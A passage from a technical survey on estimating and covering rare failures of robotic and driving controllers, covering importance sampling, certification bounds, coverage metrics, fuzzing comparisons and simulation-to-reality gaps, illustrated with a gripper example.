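where yᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. If the proposal draws a condition 1,000 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as q can produce every failing condition that occurs in use.

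The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) [∫ f(ξ) p(ξ)² / q(ξ) dξ − P_fail²],

which is large if q rarely draws failures that are common in use. For a controller that always gives the same result at the same settings, the ideal proposal is

q*(ξ) = f(ξ) p(ξ) / P_fail.

The ideal proposal distribution draws only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use. Every importance weight then equals P_fail, the probability of failure, so a single run gives the exact answer. Corso and colleagues explain that nobody can build this proposal, because its formula contains P_fail, which the test is meant to find. Testers approximate it from failures they have already found, for instance through adaptive stress testing or diffusion-based sampling. If those failures leave out a failure mode, the approximation usually does too.

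### When the proposal misses a failure mode

Suppose the gripper's operator has banned the loads in region A, but staff break the ban once in 10,000 lifts. Boxes in pocket B come up four times in 10,000 lifts. The true failure probability is therefore 0.0005.

A search has found only A. The tester builds a proposal that puts 80% of its draws in A, sampling conditions there in proportion to how often they occur in use, and the rest on nearby conditions where the gripper passes. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.8, or 0.000125. After 10,000 runs with about 8,000 failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.0001, with a 95% interval from 0.000099 to 0.000101. The true rate is five times the estimate, but repeating the test would give almost the same result each time.

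This proposal breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate, because it never draws from B. But a proposal can satisfy the condition and still fail in practice. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a disturbance that follows a standard normal distribution and causes failures in both tails. Suppose the controller fails when the disturbance is at least 4 standard deviations from zero in either direction, and the proposal is the same distribution centred on +4. The proposal produces a value below −4 only about six times in 10¹⁶ draws, and each such draw has a weight of more than 26 billion. The estimate is correct on average only because of these rare draws, so any test of practical size will give about half the true failure probability.

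Arief and colleagues saw the same thing in a two-dimensional example with two failure regions and no controller. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found one region and underestimated the probability by about 50%, even though the relative error calculated from its own runs was mostly below 5%. It did well with two bell curves, but a tester facing an unknown controller doesn't know how many to use.

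The usual safeguard is to take some of the draws from the operating distribution:

q(ξ) = α q_s(ξ) + (1 − α) p(ξ),

where q_s is the proposal built from the search. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), because q is at least (1 − α)p everywhere. Suppose the gripper's tester takes a tenth of the 10,000 draws from the operating distribution. The chance that none of these 1,000 safeguard draws lands in B is 0.9996¹⁰⁰⁰, or 67%. A draw that does land there has a weight of 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate:

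| Safeguard draws in B | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 67% | 0.0001 |
| one | 27% | 0.0011 |
| two or more | 6% | 0.0021 or more |

The average over these outcomes is 0.0005, as it should be, but no single test comes close to it. In two out of three tests, the tester gets the same confident underestimate as before. But a hit on B is easy to notice, because its weight is about 70,000 times that of a failure in A, and the tester can then add B to the proposal and rerun the test. A 95% chance of a hit would take about 7,490 draws, the same as in plain random sampling and three-quarters of the budget.

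### Proposals that depend on the state

The problem gets harder when disturbances change at every time step. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, test an F-16's ground-avoidance system with six disturbances at each of 200 steps, so a single run involves 1,200 numbers. They don't fit a proposal to all of these at once. A neural network takes the current state s of the simulation and returns a bell curve from which to draw the next disturbance x. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps:

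w = Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ).

The network learns as follows:

1. Train it to reproduce the ordinary disturbances, then simulate a first set of runs.
2. Simulate a new batch of runs with the current network. Save each run's score and weight for the final estimate.
3. Pair each new run with a run from the current set. Replace the old run with probability min(1, w̃_new/w̃_old), where w̃ is the run's weight multiplied by a number that rises smoothly from near 0 for a safe run to near 1 for a clear failure.
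4. Adjust the network to make the runs in the set more probable, and return to step 2.

The smooth multiplier lets the network learn from near misses before it has found any failures. After a fixed number of rounds, the saved runs are used to estimate how often the controller fails.

Delecki and colleagues compared this method with random simulation, a cross-entropy method that ignores the state, and the method from *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022). They describe none of the four controllers as learned. The pendulum has a rule-based controller, for example, and the car at the pedestrian crossing follows a standard hand-written driving model. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average size of the error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true rate:

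| | Pendulum | Pedestrian crossing | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failures per 100,000 runs | 1.96 | 5.90 | 2.23 | 6.59 |
| Random simulation | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

Each "true" failure rate comes from 10 million random runs. The pendulum controller failed in about 196 of them, which gives a standard error of 7% of the estimated rate, so this "true" rate is no more precise than the new method's result.

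The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method sampled only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, yet varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials. Agreement between trials is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right. The state-dependent proposal avoids this error because it can push the pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning.

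The method changes only the disturbances during a run and draws the starting conditions at their ordinary frequency. It would be no better than random sampling for the gripper, because the gripper's friction and load stay fixed throughout an episode.

### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use safeguard draws to derive an upper bound on the failure probability. They start from a set of conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and test how often that prediction is wrong:

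1. Search the set with a Gaussian process that favours uncertain points near the predicted boundary, with some random draws.
2. Enclose the predicted failures in a simple shape. A uniform distribution over this shape becomes q_s.
3. Mix q_s with the operating distribution as above, draw N conditions from the mixture, and run the controller.
4. Calculate the bound

ε = P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + [7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))] · 1/(1 − α),

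where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The true failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β.

They tried this on two hand-written controllers. In a braking task, the simplified model assumed that a car could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated car braked at only 3 m/s². The car crashed in 0.845% of the conditions. The gap between the weighted bound and this figure shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, compared with roughly 1/√N for a bound from random sampling. In the other task, a quadrotor had to stay within a band of heights. With a million runs and β at one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the random-sampling bound was 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The enclosing shape missed some of the quadrotor's failures, but the bound still accounted for them because 85% of the draws came from the operating distribution.

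The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the failure region, and it holds even if the search missed whole failure modes. But it assumes that the N draws are independent and come from a proposal fixed in advance, so the runs that shaped the proposal cannot count towards the bound. It also takes the operating distribution and the simulator's pass/fail results as given. DNV, which employs one of the paper's authors, calls the resulting evidence conditional for this reason in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

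The gripper example shows how loose the guaranteed bound can be. With 10,000 draws, a tenth of them safeguards, and β = 0.05, a test that misses B gives a bound of about 0.0087, which is valid but 17 times the true rate. If all 10,000 runs had used ordinary random sampling, five failures would be typical, and the bound would be about 0.001.

Nearly all of the 0.0087 comes from the last term of the formula, which at 95% confidence is about 8.6 divided by the number of safeguard draws. Random sampling that finds no failures gives an upper bound of about 3 divided by the number of runs. A better formula might narrow this gap, but it would still need safeguard draws, because only they can reach a failure mode the search missed. The two test problems suited the method because their failure rates were around 1%, so random sampling could already find plenty of failures and the task was to measure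 the rate more precisely. Certifying a rate of one in a million would still take millions of runs.

Arief and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that a controller that fails under one condition also fails under every more extreme one. If it passes under a condition, all milder conditions must then be safe. They train a neural network to mark out a region containing every condition not yet shown to be safe, and estimate the probability that a condition falls in this region, which is larger than the failure region itself. For a hand-written car-following controller, they calculate that 1,000 runs would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, while random simulation would take 3.7 months.

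Region A has the required shape, since a heavier or more slippery box is always worse. Pocket B does not, because the gripper passes at x = 0.5, y = 0.5, where the box is both heavier and more slippery than any in B. The method would therefore classify B as safe without any runs there, and the resulting upper bound could be well below the true failure probability. Arief and colleagues say only that the car-following task is close to having the right shape.

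### A walking robot that rarely falls

These estimates are all for hand-written controllers. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to learned ones in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They simulated a four-legged robot, the Go2, walking over ground with bumps and hollows. Its original policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so random testing would need about 280,000 runs to find 100 failures.

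He and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Dense-AI used about 120,000 weighted runs per policy instead. A small neural network rates 10,000 possible pieces of terrain by how likely they are to make the robot fail. If any rating is above 0.3, the test usually draws the next piece in proportion to the ratings, with 1% of the probability spread evenly over all 10,000. Otherwise, it gives every piece an equal chance.

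The original policy failed in at least 681 of its weighted runs, whereas the same number of random runs would have produced about 43 failures. Further training and a rule for switching between the old and new policies reduced the estimated failure rate to 1.5 in 10,000.

This test has a weaker safeguard than the one Dietrich and colleagues used. The 1% share limits the weight of each draw to 100, but the weight of a run is the product of the weights of up to 30 steps, so it has no useful limit. The same network also selects the training terrain and controls when the robot switches policies. If it rates dangerous terrain as safe, the robot may get little training there, fail to switch policies, and rarely face that terrain in the test. A separate batch of purely random runs would be a useful check.

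He and colleagues also ran 50 weighted trials on a real arm that puts a banana on a plate, controlled by versions of the learned VLA model π0.5. They report an effective sample size of

(Σ W)² / Σ W² = 12.44,

where W is the weight of a trial. This means that the weights are as uneven as if only about 12 of the 50 trials counted. That sounds worse than it is for measuring failures, because the trials with small weights are mostly the risky ones that the test chose to repeat. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. Fifty ordinary trials would have given an interval of roughly 2% to 20%.

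The researchers calculated this interval with the bootstrap, which resamples the recorded trials many times and recalculates the estimate each time. The interval cannot account for a failure mode that did not occur in any of the 50 trials.

### Where the operating distribution comes from

The walking robot's failure rate applies to terrain drawn evenly from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height, with bumps up to 10 cm high and hollows up to 10 cm deep. Streets and building sites have a different mix of terrain, so the failure rate there could be different.

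If a tester uses an estimated distribution p̂ instead of the true p, the result is off by

∫ f(ξ) [p̂(ξ) − p(ξ)] dξ.

Errors in p̂ matter only inside the failure region, where data are often scarcest. If p̂ misplaces 1% of use, the estimated failure probability can be off by one percentage point, 20 times the gripper's true failure rate. More simulation doesn't correct this error, because it only makes the estimate more precise for the wrong distribution.

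A small error in the assumed spread of a distribution can have a large effect on the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a runway detector failed only on approaches steeper than 5 degrees. With a mean of 3 degrees and the standard deviation of 0.5 degrees that Moss and colleagues assumed, such approaches occur about 3 times in 100,000. If the standard deviation were really 0.6 degrees, they would occur about 43 times in 100,000.

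Reliability engineers call the operating distribution an operational profile, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) argues that assessments of learned systems should model it explicitly. A usage log is the natural source. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which is about teams of language-model agents, sorts logged tasks into K categories and gives a range for the share of each one. If m of M logged tasks fall in a category, this kind of model puts its share between

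m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s),

where s expresses how cautious the assessor wants to be. A log of 2,000 gripper lifts has a 45% chance of containing no box from pocket B. With s = 2, B's share could then be anything from 0 to 0.1%, and the estimated failure probability has to carry that whole range. Fortunately, the operator can log boxes without using the robot, so a warehouse's existing records might supply millions of entries.

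Those records have to include friction as well as weight, because a log of weights alone can't show how often boxes fall in B. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines a similar gap in failure records. If a record shows that a car's hazard alarm failed, but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm, the assessor should make a weaker claim about its reliability.

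Even a detailed log has no data beyond the most extreme condition recorded. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, work out when this matters, using sums of independent random inputs instead of a controller. If extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve, a large sum usually comes from many somewhat high inputs, so cutting off the far tail changes its estimated probability little. If extreme values are more common, as in a power law, a large sum usually comes from one enormous input. A distribution that stops at the largest recorded value excludes that input, and the estimated probability can fall almost to zero. By analogy, a log of ordinary weather might be adequate for a drone that crashes after a minute of fairly strong wind, but not for one that crashes in a single exceptional gust.

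The bootstrap does not reliably reveal this error either. With power-law inputs, Huang and colleagues found that the bootstrap vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of data points approached one divided by the probability they wanted to estimate. Fitting a separate curve to the largest values helped somewhat but could introduce bias. A standard estimate of how heavy the tail is identified the cases where the intervals were likely to be too narrow, so a tester can use it to decide when to collect more data.

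A tester who saves the conditions, result and proposal density for every run can recalculate the failure rate when better usage data arrive, because only p changes in the weights. If staff using the gripper broke the ban on heavy loads ten times as often, the 8,000 failures in region A would give the new rate for A without another simulation. The saved runs can help estimate the new rate for pocket B only if some of them landed there.

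## How much of the failure region the searches cover

Whether any run landed in pocket B is a question of coverage. Besides the share of a failure region, its boundary or its failure modes that a test has reached, researchers also use that word for the share of cells in a descriptor grid that contain a run or, in stricter versions, a failure. The gripper example shows how much these four measures can disagree. In this table, a point counts as covered if a failing run lies within 0.05 of it. The cells are those of the earlier four-by-four grid of friction and load, in which four cells contain failures:

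| Failing runs | Boundary | Region | Cells | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with the heaviest, most slippery boxes | 0% | 14% | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| 36 along the slanted edge of A | 90% | 26% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| About 125, from 1,000 uniform draws that missed B | 87% | 99% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| One in the middle of A and one in the middle of B | 10% | 7% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

An engineer looking for faults to fix would learn most from the two failures in the last row, but an operator who needs a map of unsafe loads would want the uniform draws. The 500 failures in the corner would help neither of them much.

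A search that covers every cell can also miss failure modes. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) describes a systematic test that ran at least once in each of 5,075 cells and still missed four failure patterns. A single run can miss any failure that takes up only part of its cell, as B does in the gripper's grid.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by the average distance between the failures found. In one experiment, on a driving perception system rather than a controller, choosing scenes only for novelty gave a coverage of 0.91, and about 11% of the scenes were failures. Without the novelty rule or any spreading of each batch, coverage fell to 0.48, but the share of failures rose to 32%. The measure is easy to compute because it doesn't require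 knowing the true failure region, but for the same reason it can't show how much of that region a test missed. For example, two failures at opposite ends of a failure region would score higher than a hundred spread evenly across it.

### Multi-objective search against random draws

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, compared the results of multi-objective searches with a known failure region. These searches optimise several scores at once. One condition beats another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. The search moves towards the Pareto set, which is the set of conditions that no other condition beats.

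The main test system was an industrial valet parking system with a lidar object detector, a path planner and a path follower. The researchers call it deep-learning-enabled but do not describe the planner or the follower as learned. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. Each run is scored on the distance between car and pedestrian, adjusted so that a pedestrian in front of the car counts as worse, and on the car's speed at the closest point. The researchers set three increasingly strict definitions of failure, each requiring the car to be both too close and too fast.

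To obtain a reference failure region, they ran the system at every point of a grid with 25 values per parameter, 15,625 runs in all. The loosest definition gave 558 failures, the middle one 90 and the strictest 62. They then measured each search by its Coverage Inverted Distance,

CID = (1/|Z|) Σ_z min_a ‖z − a‖,

where z runs over the reference failures Z and a over the failures that the search found. This is the average distance from a reference failure to the nearest failure found, so lower is better.

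They compared random sampling with NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidates through the parameter space. They also tried a version of NSGA-II that rewards distance from earlier tests and regularly replaces its weakest candidates with random ones. Each method had 2,000 runs per search, and the table gives the average CID over ten searches:

| Share of grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
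|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average in every row. Its lead shrank as failures became rarer, and under the strictest definition it was no longer statistically significant against either version of NSGA-II. On the other test system, a neural network that classifies handwritten digits and is not a controller, random sampling was significantly better than all three searches under all three failure definitions. Adding diversity closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling, averaged over both systems.

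A search can find many failures without covering much of the failure region. In one comparison using the loosest definition of failure, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89, but the 429 were packed closely together. NSGA-II also needed fewer iterations on average to find its first failure, 1.5 compared with 5.

Sorokin and colleagues explain the clustering geometrically. When a search optimises two scores, the Pareto set is usually a curve, but the failing conditions fill an area or a volume, so a search that converges on the curve leaves most of the failure region unsampled.

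Suppose the gripper's tester looks for failures with as much excess load and friction as possible, because drops on a grippy surface are more surprising. For any given friction, the heaviest box is best, so the failures in the Pareto set all lie along the top edge of region A. The average point in A is 0.17 away from that edge. With 1,000 uniform draws, the average distance to the nearest failure found would be about 0.016. None of pocket B is in the Pareto set, because a heavier box with slightly more friction beats every box in it.

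This explanation concerns where the search ends, but the CID figures include every failure found along the way, so they also depend on how quickly the search converges. A slower, more exploratory search could do better. The study doesn't cover methods designed to spread out their search, such as MAP-Elites or diffusion-based sampling.

CID can hide a missed failure mode too. If the 1,000 uniform draws miss B, the gripper's CID rises only from about 0.016 to 0.018, because B makes up so little of the failure region.

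### Why true coverage is usually unknown

Sorokin and colleagues could calculate CID only because their system had just three parameters. They report that the reference grid took 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. Even at the lower figure, a grid of the same density would take 45 days with four parameters and 77 years with six. This growth is even steeper than in the APL boundary tests because a grid has to fill the whole space rather than just follow a surface.

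The grid can also miss failures. If a tester places a grid with a spacing of 0.04 at random over the gripper's square, there is a one in four chance that a point lands in B. If none does, the reference region consists of A alone, and a search that never finds B can still get a perfect score. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that some failure regions may be smaller than the gaps in their grid. They repeated the comparison with coarser grids and with a different way of spreading the points, and random sampling still had the best average every time.

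For larger systems, they suggest building the reference region from a surrogate model, or testing the search on mathematical functions with planted failures. As described earlier, a surrogate predicts a pass in any pocket of failures that its training runs missed. Planted failures avoid this problem, but a search that finds them may still do badly on a real controller.

### The 2023 lane-keeping competition

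Another substitute for a reference region is to pool the failures that several tools find. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) did this for six programs that generate roads to make a car leave its lane. The tests used two controllers. BeamNG.AI, which comes with the driving simulator, is not learned and is given the shape of the whole road in advance. DAVE-2 is a version of the learned steering controller that GenBo tested.

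Each tool had three hours per search, with six searches on BeamNG.AI and five on DAVE-2. The organisers placed every failure in a grid with four descriptors: the range of directions the road takes, its sharpest bend, how much the steering varies, and how close the car drives to the edge of the lane. With ten intervals each, the grid has 10,000 cells. A tool's coverage is the number of cells in which it found a failure, divided by the number in which any tool found one. These are averages per search:

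| Tool | BeamNG.AI: failures | BeamNG.AI: coverage | DAVE-2: failures | DAVE-2: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 13.8% | 6.0 | 8.5% |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 9.1% | 4.2 | 5.9% |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 6.4% | 0.4 | 0.6% |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 4.3% | 1.4 | 2.0% |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 0.6% | 2.4 | 3.4% |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.3% |

The published ranking appears to swap the coverage figures for the two controllers by mistake. As printed, WOGAN would have ten times as much coverage with 0.4 failures as with 22.8. The table above switches the figures back, which also matches the competition's own plots and leaves the overall ranking unchanged.

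CRAG, which builds roads from combinations of segment lengths and bends, had the highest coverage on both controllers. But coverage gives almost no information here beyond the failure counts. On DAVE-2, the figures imply that the 73 failures from all the searches fell into about 71 different cells, so nearly every failure counted as a new kind. A coarser grid would have shown whether CRAG's failures were more varied.

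Pooling also makes a tool's coverage score depend on which other tools take part. A kind of failure that all six tools missed doesn't lower any score, but a seventh tool that found new failures would lower the scores of the other six. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) has the same limitation, though it groups the pooled failures into clusters instead of cells and tests a language-model assistant for cars, not a controller.

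The 2023 competition had no random baseline, so its results don't show whether any tool covered more of the failure region than random roads would have. It also didn't compare the two controllers fairly, because BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h and failed only when more than 85% of the car was outside the lane, while DAVE-2 drove at up to 25 km/h and had a failure threshold of 10%.

### Counting kinds of crash

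Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did include random testing. They compared it with five fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of test inputs to trigger crashes, on three learned controllers. They counted a crash only if a second, more robust controller completed the same task. Each method had 12 hours, repeated five times. These are the averages for the hardest task, driving in CARLA with 63 varied parameters:

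| Method | Crashes | Clusters of crash behaviour | Clusters of crash conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 157 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| QDFuzz | 195 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| G-Model | 188 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 140 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 77 | 8.4 | 10.0 |

MDPFuzz caused the most crashes, but those crashes showed the least varied behaviour. They formed 2.0 behaviour clusters, the lowest possible score, because the rule that sets the number of clusters can't return one. Random testing found half as many crashes but about three times as many behaviour clusters. G-Model, which generates conditions with a diffusion model, had the most behaviour clusters but the fewest condition clusters, so the two counts are not interchangeable. The results also vary a lot between repeats. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's crash count is more than half its average.

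Kang and colleagues found that different methods produced crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions. This suggests that each method reached only a small part of the failure region, though it doesn't show how large the region is.

Which method covers the most clusters can depend on how many clusters the researchers choose, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with every number from 2 to 40 in the DreamTest experiments on learned controllers. On the driving task, with each method simply ranking random candidates, several older failure predictors covered more clusters than DreamTest when the clusters were few and broad, but DreamTest led when they were many and narrow.

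### Estimating the share of unseen modes

A tester with no reference region can still estimate how much is missing from a random sample. The usual tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. It needs only two numbers: n, the number of failures sampled, and f₁, the number of modes that appear exactly once among them. The probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about

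f₁ / n.

Suppose a tester draws conditions at random until 300 have failed, sorts the failures into modes, and finds that 12 of them are each the only example of their mode. Then an estimated 12/300, or about 4%, of further failures drawn the same way would show a new mode.

To see why this works, set aside one of the 300 failures and ask whether its mode appears among the other 299. The answer is no for exactly 12 of them, so 4% of the failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. In symbols, if mode i accounts for a share pᵢ of all failures, the expected value of f₁/n is

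Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the probability that a new failure belongs to a mode absent from n − 1 earlier ones. The estimate is rough when f₁ is small. With 12 single examples, the plausible range is about 2% to 7%.

The 4% is a proportion of failures, not runs. If the 300 failures came from 2,400 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new mode is 12/2,400, or 0.5%. The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing modes, because the 4% could belong to one mode or to fifty. Nor does it account for how dangerous they are.

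An estimate of zero doesn't prove that a sample is complete. When every combination of friction and load is equally common, B accounts for one gripper failure in 314, so a sample of 300 failures has a 38% chance of containing none from B. If it contains none, the estimate is 0%, but the unseen share could still be as high as about 1%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound for failure rates.

The result depends on how finely the tester divides the failures into modes. If each of the competition's 10,000 cells counts as a mode, about 95% of the DAVE-2 failures were the only failure in their cell, so nearly every further failure would belong to a new mode. This estimate is only illustrative, because the failures came from six different tools and the formula assumes independent draws from a single distribution.

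An adaptive search breaks this assumption because it returns to places where it has already found failures. In one DreamTest experiment, a genetic search returned an average of 36.8 failures, of which 33 were exact copies of failures in the training records. Repeats like these leave fewer failures that appear only once, which lowers the estimate even if the search has covered very little of the failure region.

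The estimate's main limitation is that it excludes conditions the sampler never draws. If the gripper's tester caps friction at 0.7, B is outside the sampled range. Every failure then comes from A, the estimate is 0% however long the test runs, and no other calculation on the results can reveal B.

### When to search and when to sample

Random sampling works well when failures are common enough to turn up in the available runs. It doesn't favour any part of the failure region, so a part with 10% of the failing conditions supplies about 10% of the failures found. It also allows simple statistics, including the failure rate with its standard error and the Good–Turing estimate. Speed is a further advantage in simple tasks. Kang and colleagues ran about 445,000 random tests in 12 hours on a two-legged walking robot with a learned controller, and found 8,026 crashes in 15.8 behaviour clusters.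 SeqDivFuzz ran only about 7,400 tests because checking whether they were different took so much time, and it found 97 crashes in two clusters.

That advantage disappears when each simulation takes minutes or when failures are very rare. In 50 runs on the learned parking controller, which fails in about 1.4% of conditions, random sampling found an average of 0.5 new failures, compared with 14.5 for the best DreamTest search. For a controller that fails as rarely as the humanoid, 2,000 random runs would almost certainly cover none of the failure region, so even a search that stays in one corner covers more. Random sampling can also be inefficient when the controller usually fails and the tester wants conditions where it sometimes succeeds, as the uniform baseline for Q-DEG showed.

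A search that isn't pushed to explore may do little better than random sampling. Parashar and colleagues tested RT-1-X, a learned controller that follows written instructions, on a grasping task scored only as pass or fail. Without its novelty rule, their search did about as well as random sampling because it relied too heavily on the few failures in its starting data. Ruan and colleagues describe a similar problem in driving tests, where adversaries limited only by physics can converge on the most extreme manoeuvres.

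Poor coverage also affects repairs. After Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot's controller on crashes from QDFuzz, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes than before, but random testing found 15% more. Testing the repair with QDFuzz alone would have made the controller look safer.

A sensible plan is to begin with a batch of random runs. If 1,000 runs produce 30 or more failures, further random draws will probably show the shape of the failure region better than a search that maximises severity. If they produce none, the tester has an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate and can spend the remaining runs on a search. The tester should record the random failures and the search failures separately, because combining them would invalidate both the failure rate and the Good–Turing estimate.

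## Conditions the simulator does not contain

Even a test that reached every failure region in the simulator would only describe the simulator. The real machine can differ from it in three ways, which the gripper example illustrates:

- A simulated failure may not happen in reality. Suppose the drops in pocket B come from an error in how the simulator calculates contact between the fingers and a light box. The real gripper lifts these boxes without trouble.
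- The simulator may be unable to produce a real failure. Damp cardboard sags, so the real gripper drops damp boxes, but the simulator treats every box as rigid.
- The tester may not have listed a condition as a parameter. The gripper misses boxes in dim light. The simulator can dim the lights, but every episode ran at the default setting.

Let f_sim(ξ) be the failure probability in the simulator, and f_real(ξ) the failure probability on the real machine, averaged over everything the tester did not set, such as damp and light. The true failure probability is then

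P_real = ∫ f_sim(ξ) p(ξ) dξ + ∫ [f_real(ξ) − f_sim(ξ)] p(ξ) dξ.

More runs or a better search make the estimate of the first integral more precise but give no information about the second. If a retrained gripper passes a million simulated episodes, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate in simulation below 0.0003%. If one real box in 100 is damp and the gripper fails on every damp box, the real rate is at least 1%, more than 3,000 times higher.

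Searching can make false alarms more common, because a search that rewards failures also rewards any simulator error that causes them. For example, Bhatt and colleagues' search found positions that the real arm could reach but the simulated arm could not.

### Rebuilding a recorded flight

Average scores can differ greatly between simulation and reality, as they did for OpenAI's robot hand, but they don't show whether individual failures match. The APL sea trials tested individual predictions, and only two of the five boundary pairs clearly matched the simulation.

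One way to get a closer match is to start from a real recording. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, presents a tool called Surrealist, which takes the log of a drone's flight and looks for a simulated scene that produces the same path:

1. Place a rough obstacle in the simulator, fly the mission five times and average the paths.
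2. Change one property of the obstacle, such as its position or rotation, by the same step in both directions, and fly both versions.
3. Keep whichever change brings the simulated path closer to the recorded one. Double the step after several improvements in the same direction, and halve it when neither direction helps.
4. Repeat with the other properties until the budget runs out.

The distance between the paths comes from dynamic time warping, which pairs up their points so that a difference in speed alone counts for little:

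D(i, j) = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)},

where sᵢ and tⱼ are points on the simulated and recorded paths and d is the straight-line distance between them. The value at the end of both paths is the total distance.

MazraehKhatiri rebuilt one real flight, in which a drone avoided a 12-metre cargo container in an empty car park. The drone's obstacle avoidance, part of the PX4 autopilot, is a conventional planner rather than a learned one. Searches from two starting scenes reached average distances of 63 and 59. Repeated runs of the same simulation differ by about 58.5, so the match was nearly as good as the simulator's randomness allows.

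The search fitted the scene to the flight path and then measured the fit on that same path, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Repeated searches also ended with different obstacles, so more than one scene can explain the flight. A better check would use the rebuilt scene to predict a second flight.

Surrealist can then search for harder variants by moving obstacles closer to the drone's path. MazraehKhatiri tested this on a separate simulated scene, where the drone initially flew safely around a large building. After the search added and moved a second obstacle, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. All these crashes were simulated, so the real flight is evidence that Surrealist can reproduce a safe flight in simulation, but not evidence of whether a real drone would also crash.

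The robot maker ANYbotics used an adapted version of Surrealist for six months on its four-legged inspection robots. MazraehKhatiri treats the navigation software as a black box and does not say whether the tested versions were learned, although the company trains navigation models by machine learning. One engineer reported never having seen a failure that Surrealist had not already produced. That is hard to reconcile with the two new kinds of failure that first appeared in field tests. The team then used Surrealist to look for simulated scenes that would reproduce them. In a survey of eight engineers, the main worries were missing sensor noise and oversimplified obstacles, both of which affect what the robot perceives.

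### Forecasts from edited images

Learned controllers that work from camera images are especially sensitive to such differences. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, avoid simulated physics and graphics altogether. They forecast how a policy will perform under a new condition from edited photographs:

1. Take the first camera image from each of a set of ordinary episodes. Have an image generator add the new condition, such as blue lighting, and discard poor edits.
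2. Feed each edited image to the policy and record the network's internal representation of it.
3. Measure how far this is, on average, from the most similar representations of ordinary images.
4. Flag the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
5. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of edited images flagged.

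Majumdar and colleagues tested two learned policies that grasp objects. Both succeeded about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions. The researchers then made twelve changes to the real scene, including coloured lights, extra objects and a different table height, and ran more than 500 real trials. They also made forecasts from real photographs of the changed scenes. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the forecasts put the twelve conditions in exactly the right order:

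| | First policy | Second policy |
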